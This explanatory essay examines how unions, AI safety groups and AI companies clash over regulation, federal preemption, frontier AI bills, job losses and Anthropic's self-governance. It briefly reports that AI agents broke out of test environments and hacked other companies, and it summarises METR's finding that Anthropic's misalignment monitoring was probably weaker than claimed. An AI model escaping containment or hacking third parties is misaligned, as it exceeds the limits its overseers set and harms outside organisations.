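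## Trade unions, safety bodies and AI companies' self-governance

Hollywood's unions could bargain over AI because studios still need writers and actors. A call-center union has much less leverage over an employer that wants to replace its members, so it has more reason to ask the government for help. If resentment over lost work had turned unions against AI safety bodies, their requests to governments should reflect it.

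### The letter about Bletchley Park

On November 1 and 2, 2023, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where politicians and technology executives discussed the dangers of the most advanced models. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organizations called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak (Connected by Data, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, 2023). Connected by Data, a campaign group, organized the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the main federation of British unions. Ekklesia reported that the signatories included the AFL-CIO, the TUC's American counterpart, and international confederations that represent tens of millions of workers.

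The signatories objected that the summit was a "closed-door event" that had marginalized the people most affected by AI while a few corporations tried to shape the rules. In the text published by UNI Global Union, one of the signatories, they also called the summit "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks to human existence, when AI was already influencing whom employers hired and fired.

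An invitation to the summit would have addressed only part of the signatories' complaint, since a union official could have attended both days and heard only about risks such as biological weapons. The signatories mainly criticised the summit and did not oppose testing AI models, although Sunak had announced Britain's testing institute four days before their letter.

### Unions and safety groups on the same side

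By 2026 some American union leaders were also warning about existential risk. In September Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), said that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*. The AFT belongs to the AFL-CIO, which had signed the letter calling such risks remote. Dawn reported that the AFT and SAG-AFTRA also signed a declaration on AI alongside the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Max Tegmark praised the coalition's breadth. He leads the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most advanced models.

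The change probably happened partly because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, which made the danger look less remote. Both unions and safety groups also opposed efforts by some members of Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Their alliance could end once that dispute is settled.

The AFT has meanwhile grown less friendly toward the AI companies. In July 2025 it announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies that make AI tools for schools, but by May 2026 Weingarten was calling for limits on students' use of those tools, according to Sparks (2026). Her reasons were more about children than teachers' jobs.

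Union leaders' views are only a rough guide to workers' views. About one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and a leader may back a safety agency that members have never heard of.

### State laws and federal preemption

American unions' main fight over AI law has been about preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In mid-2025, the AFL-CIO (2025) and other unions, including the musicians' union, asked senators to reject a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Many of the harms they listed came from the workplace, such as surveillance of workers and firing by algorithm. They wrote that because Congress had failed to pass meaningful rules, "states remain our last line of defense." The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium.

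When members of Congress tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill that November, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler (2025) wrote that it would bring the states' work to "a screeching halt". She asked lawmakers to follow the federation's own principles for AI, which include safety, privacy, training and civil rights.

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order intended to block state AI laws. The AFL-CIO, the service employees' union, the Writers Guild of America West and dozens of other groups responded in the spring with a letter to Congress, printed in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). They asked for a federal law that would set minimum standards and let states add to them. The signatories also included Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, which are better known for their work on AI safety.

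In the same letter they accused the Trump administration of doing "the bidding of tech oligarchs". So they wanted federal regulation but distrusted the people then running the federal government, much as the model by Aghion and colleagues would predict. A federal floor suits them because states can still act if federal officials do a bad job.

The case hardest to reconcile with the view that unions want safety rules came in June 2026, when union leaders opposed the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill dealt with catastrophic risks and the workforce, but it would also ban states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI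 Act*, the leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions said "Hard no", called the bill a giveaway to billionaires who "cannot be trusted to put public interest ahead of profit", and asked for "real regulation" instead.

The unions were therefore willing to lose a bill with federal safety measures to keep state laws. This was reasonable given what they were getting from the states. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on AI in the workplace that the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) had sponsored. No federal bill had given unions anything similar. Not all unions agreed, and SAG-AFTRA had welcomed Trump's plan to override state laws.

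In April, Shuler said that guardrails on AI would be a key issue for unions in the midterm elections (Ryan, 2026, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*). In November, the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027.

### What three federal bills offer workers

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), written for the newsletter Transformer, compares the three serious bills on the most advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

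| Bill | Who would test the models | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for some harms, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

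None of the three would override stronger state laws. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, would have set a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Within six months, Congress had moved toward the unions' position on preemption. Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Safety groups had pushed for the same thing, so unions can claim only some of the credit.

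The bills do little else for workers. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues lists no measures on layoffs, pay or retraining. Jacobs said Americans were worried about public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. Don Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice from "experts and safety leaders". A union could fairly ask whether that included anyone who represents workers. A search found no union statement on the three texts, two of which were only days old.

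The SAFE AI Act's liability rules show how a strong safety law can fail to help the call-center worker if he loses his job to AI. Developers would be liable for *unintended* actions that their models take against third parties, so a developer might have to pay if its AI agent broke into the call center's payroll system and leaked his bank details. But he would have no claim under the Act if his employer dismissed him because a chatbot was answering the calls as its makers intended.

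He might gain more from the SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of AI capabilities. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a way to control AI that builds its own successors, but a slower pace would also give people more time to change jobs. Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, though, and many of the changes at his firm could happen before then.

### Executives who predict job losses

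The heads of AI companies have given some of the starkest warnings about jobs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Two months later, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Federal Reserve conference that some kinds of work, such as customer support, would disappear entirely.

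These executives have told the call-center worker that he will probably lose his job and that their companies will handle the technology responsibly. Unsurprisingly, only 15 percent of Americans in Anthropic's own poll trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI.

Amodei agrees that people shouldn't have to take companies at their word. On November 30, 2026 he published an essay warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, as reported by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The essay itself, by Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements:

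- risk assessments;
- outside testing and audits;
- evaluators who work inside the companies;
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself;
- government control over the pace of the most advanced development.

A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

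None of the five elements in Amodei's outline for AI law concerns jobs, even though he has forecast 20 percent unemployment. This is partly because the outline is about the safety of the most advanced models, and he has discussed other policies elsewhere.

Until such a law exists, the public has to rely largely on what companies choose to do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but extremely slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. If he is right that they move slowly, company rules will matter for some time.

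Dario Amodei calls his case for AI companies' self-governance the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, and some people take jobs there because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also made nuclear operators safer through peer pressure, but it had the backing of an insurer and a federal regulator.

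### Candor or self-interest

One can read the executives' warnings as candor. Telling people that your product may take their jobs invites taxes, strict laws and hatred, and a firm that cared only about profit might keep quiet. Anthropic also began working with embedded evaluators before any law required it. Employees are worried too. More than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a July statement asking the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, wrote that Amodei's long January essay on AI's dangers deserved reading more for its remedies than its warnings.

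A forecast of mass job loss can also be read as an advertisement. Employers learn from it that the software can do work they now pay people for, and investors learn how large the market could be. The large majority in the CBS poll who thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers may have taken the warning as a statement of the companies' commercial goal.

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, for example by writing rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Sacks speaks for an administration that has resisted strict regulation, so he isn't neutral. He and the unions both suspect the AI companies of shaping the law to suit themselves, but the unions want more regulation and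 he wants less. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

A leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, published by Politico in October, is better evidence of self-interest than Sacks's charge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably a step backward, because it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Six weeks later Amodei was asking for the government to have the power to block risky training. He may have listened to his critics, but the Democrats had also won Congress in the meantime, which made a strict law more likely whatever he proposed, and a company benefits from helping to write a law it can't prevent.

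Anthropic's own speed limit can also support either reading. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), the company already applies a 14-day version to itself, while Amodei wants the law to impose something like 60 to 90 days. A company that waited three months while its rivals carried on would soon lose its lead and its influence over them, so one would expect a short wait even from a sincere firm, as well as from one that wants to look careful while giving up very little. Anthropic's support for a rule that hurt it more than its competitors would be better evidence of sincerity.

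### The lawsuit over slowing down

If one company can't slow down alone, several could agree to slow down together, but that may be illegal. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

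Antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then pay more or get less. The subscribers' complaint is therefore nearly the opposite of that of the call-center worker, who would welcome a delay to the next chatbot. The subscribers could come to distrust the companies for slowing down, and the worker could come to distrust them for not slowing down enough.

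Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A bill that Schiff and others introduced in July would give companies some legal protection by letting them coordinate to delay high-risk models, if their only purpose was to reduce security risks and they gave written notice first (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The subscribers may well lose, since publicly supporting an idea is not the same as making an agreement. But the case gives the companies a reason to want a law and skeptics a reason to doubt that voluntary restraint can go very far.

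### An outside check on Anthropic's claims

Some reasons for distrusting company self-governance are unrelated to jobs. In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

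METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but more because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm than because of the company's safeguards and training. Capabilities are growing quickly, so that reason could stop holding even if the company did nothing wrong. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence suggested.

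A software engineer with a secure job could lose confidence in Anthropic's safety framework after reading that review. Better safety work might restore his confidence, but it would not help the call-center worker.

The review cannot explain the low trust that Anthropic's poll found, since the interviews ended almost a year before METR published it. Probably few people have heard of the review even now. It is encouraging that the company let critics in and that they published an unflattering verdict, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's account of the examples they cannot see.

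### Four remedies for different grievances

Unions, lawmakers and the companies themselves have proposed remedies that would help with different complaints.

| Remedy | Grievance it answers | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Companies judge their own safety | Lost work |
| Worker representation | Nobody consulted the people affected | Lost income, if the workers are outvoted |
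| Legal liability | AI does damage and nobody pays | Lawful replacement by a product that works as intended |
| Sharing of gains | Companies profit while workers lose income | Loss of standing, and doubts about safety |

Evaluators would be most useful to someone who has read the METR review. Lawmakers disagree about who the evaluators should be. The SAFE AI Act would use government staff, whereas the other two bills rely on independent organizations, which the public would probably trust more, judging by Anthropic's poll. Evaluators' independence also needs legal protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found that a federal bill to protect people who report dangers at AI companies could leave out contract evaluators, who might then say less for fear of losing their livelihoods.

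Worker representation comes closest to what the signatories of the Bletchley letter asked for, but most current proposals are about the workplace. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need more bargaining power as employers adopt AI. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* recommends industry standards boards and sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate for a whole industry instead of one firm. Either would help the call-center worker even if his workplace had no union, but would help a freelance illustrator only if the rules covered people without an employer.

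Unions could also have seats on the safety bodies. Britain did this for workplace safety in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which set up a commission with three members chosen after consulting employers' organizations and three after consulting unions. An AI institute with a similar board would still test models for weapons and hacking risks, but a board member could ask what the tests missed in call centers and schools. However, workers might blame their representatives for decisions those representatives couldn't prevent, as recording musicians and younger dockers blamed their unions.

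Sharing the gains is the only remedy of the four aimed directly at lost income. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax big technology companies to pay for an AI Horizon Fund, which would support job training, paid work that leads to a credential and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) includes endorsements from the leaders of the AFT and the Teamsters. Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters called the bill the approach needed "to earn workers' trust". Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the government's labor statistics bureau, welcomed its coverage of people just starting out as well as those who lose jobs in mid-career. A fund only for laid-off workers would miss graduates who can't get hired.

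Kelly's bill is separate from the three safety bills, so Congress could pass one of those without passing his. The call-center worker would then see a new AI regulator in Washington that could stop a dangerous model but had no money for people like him.
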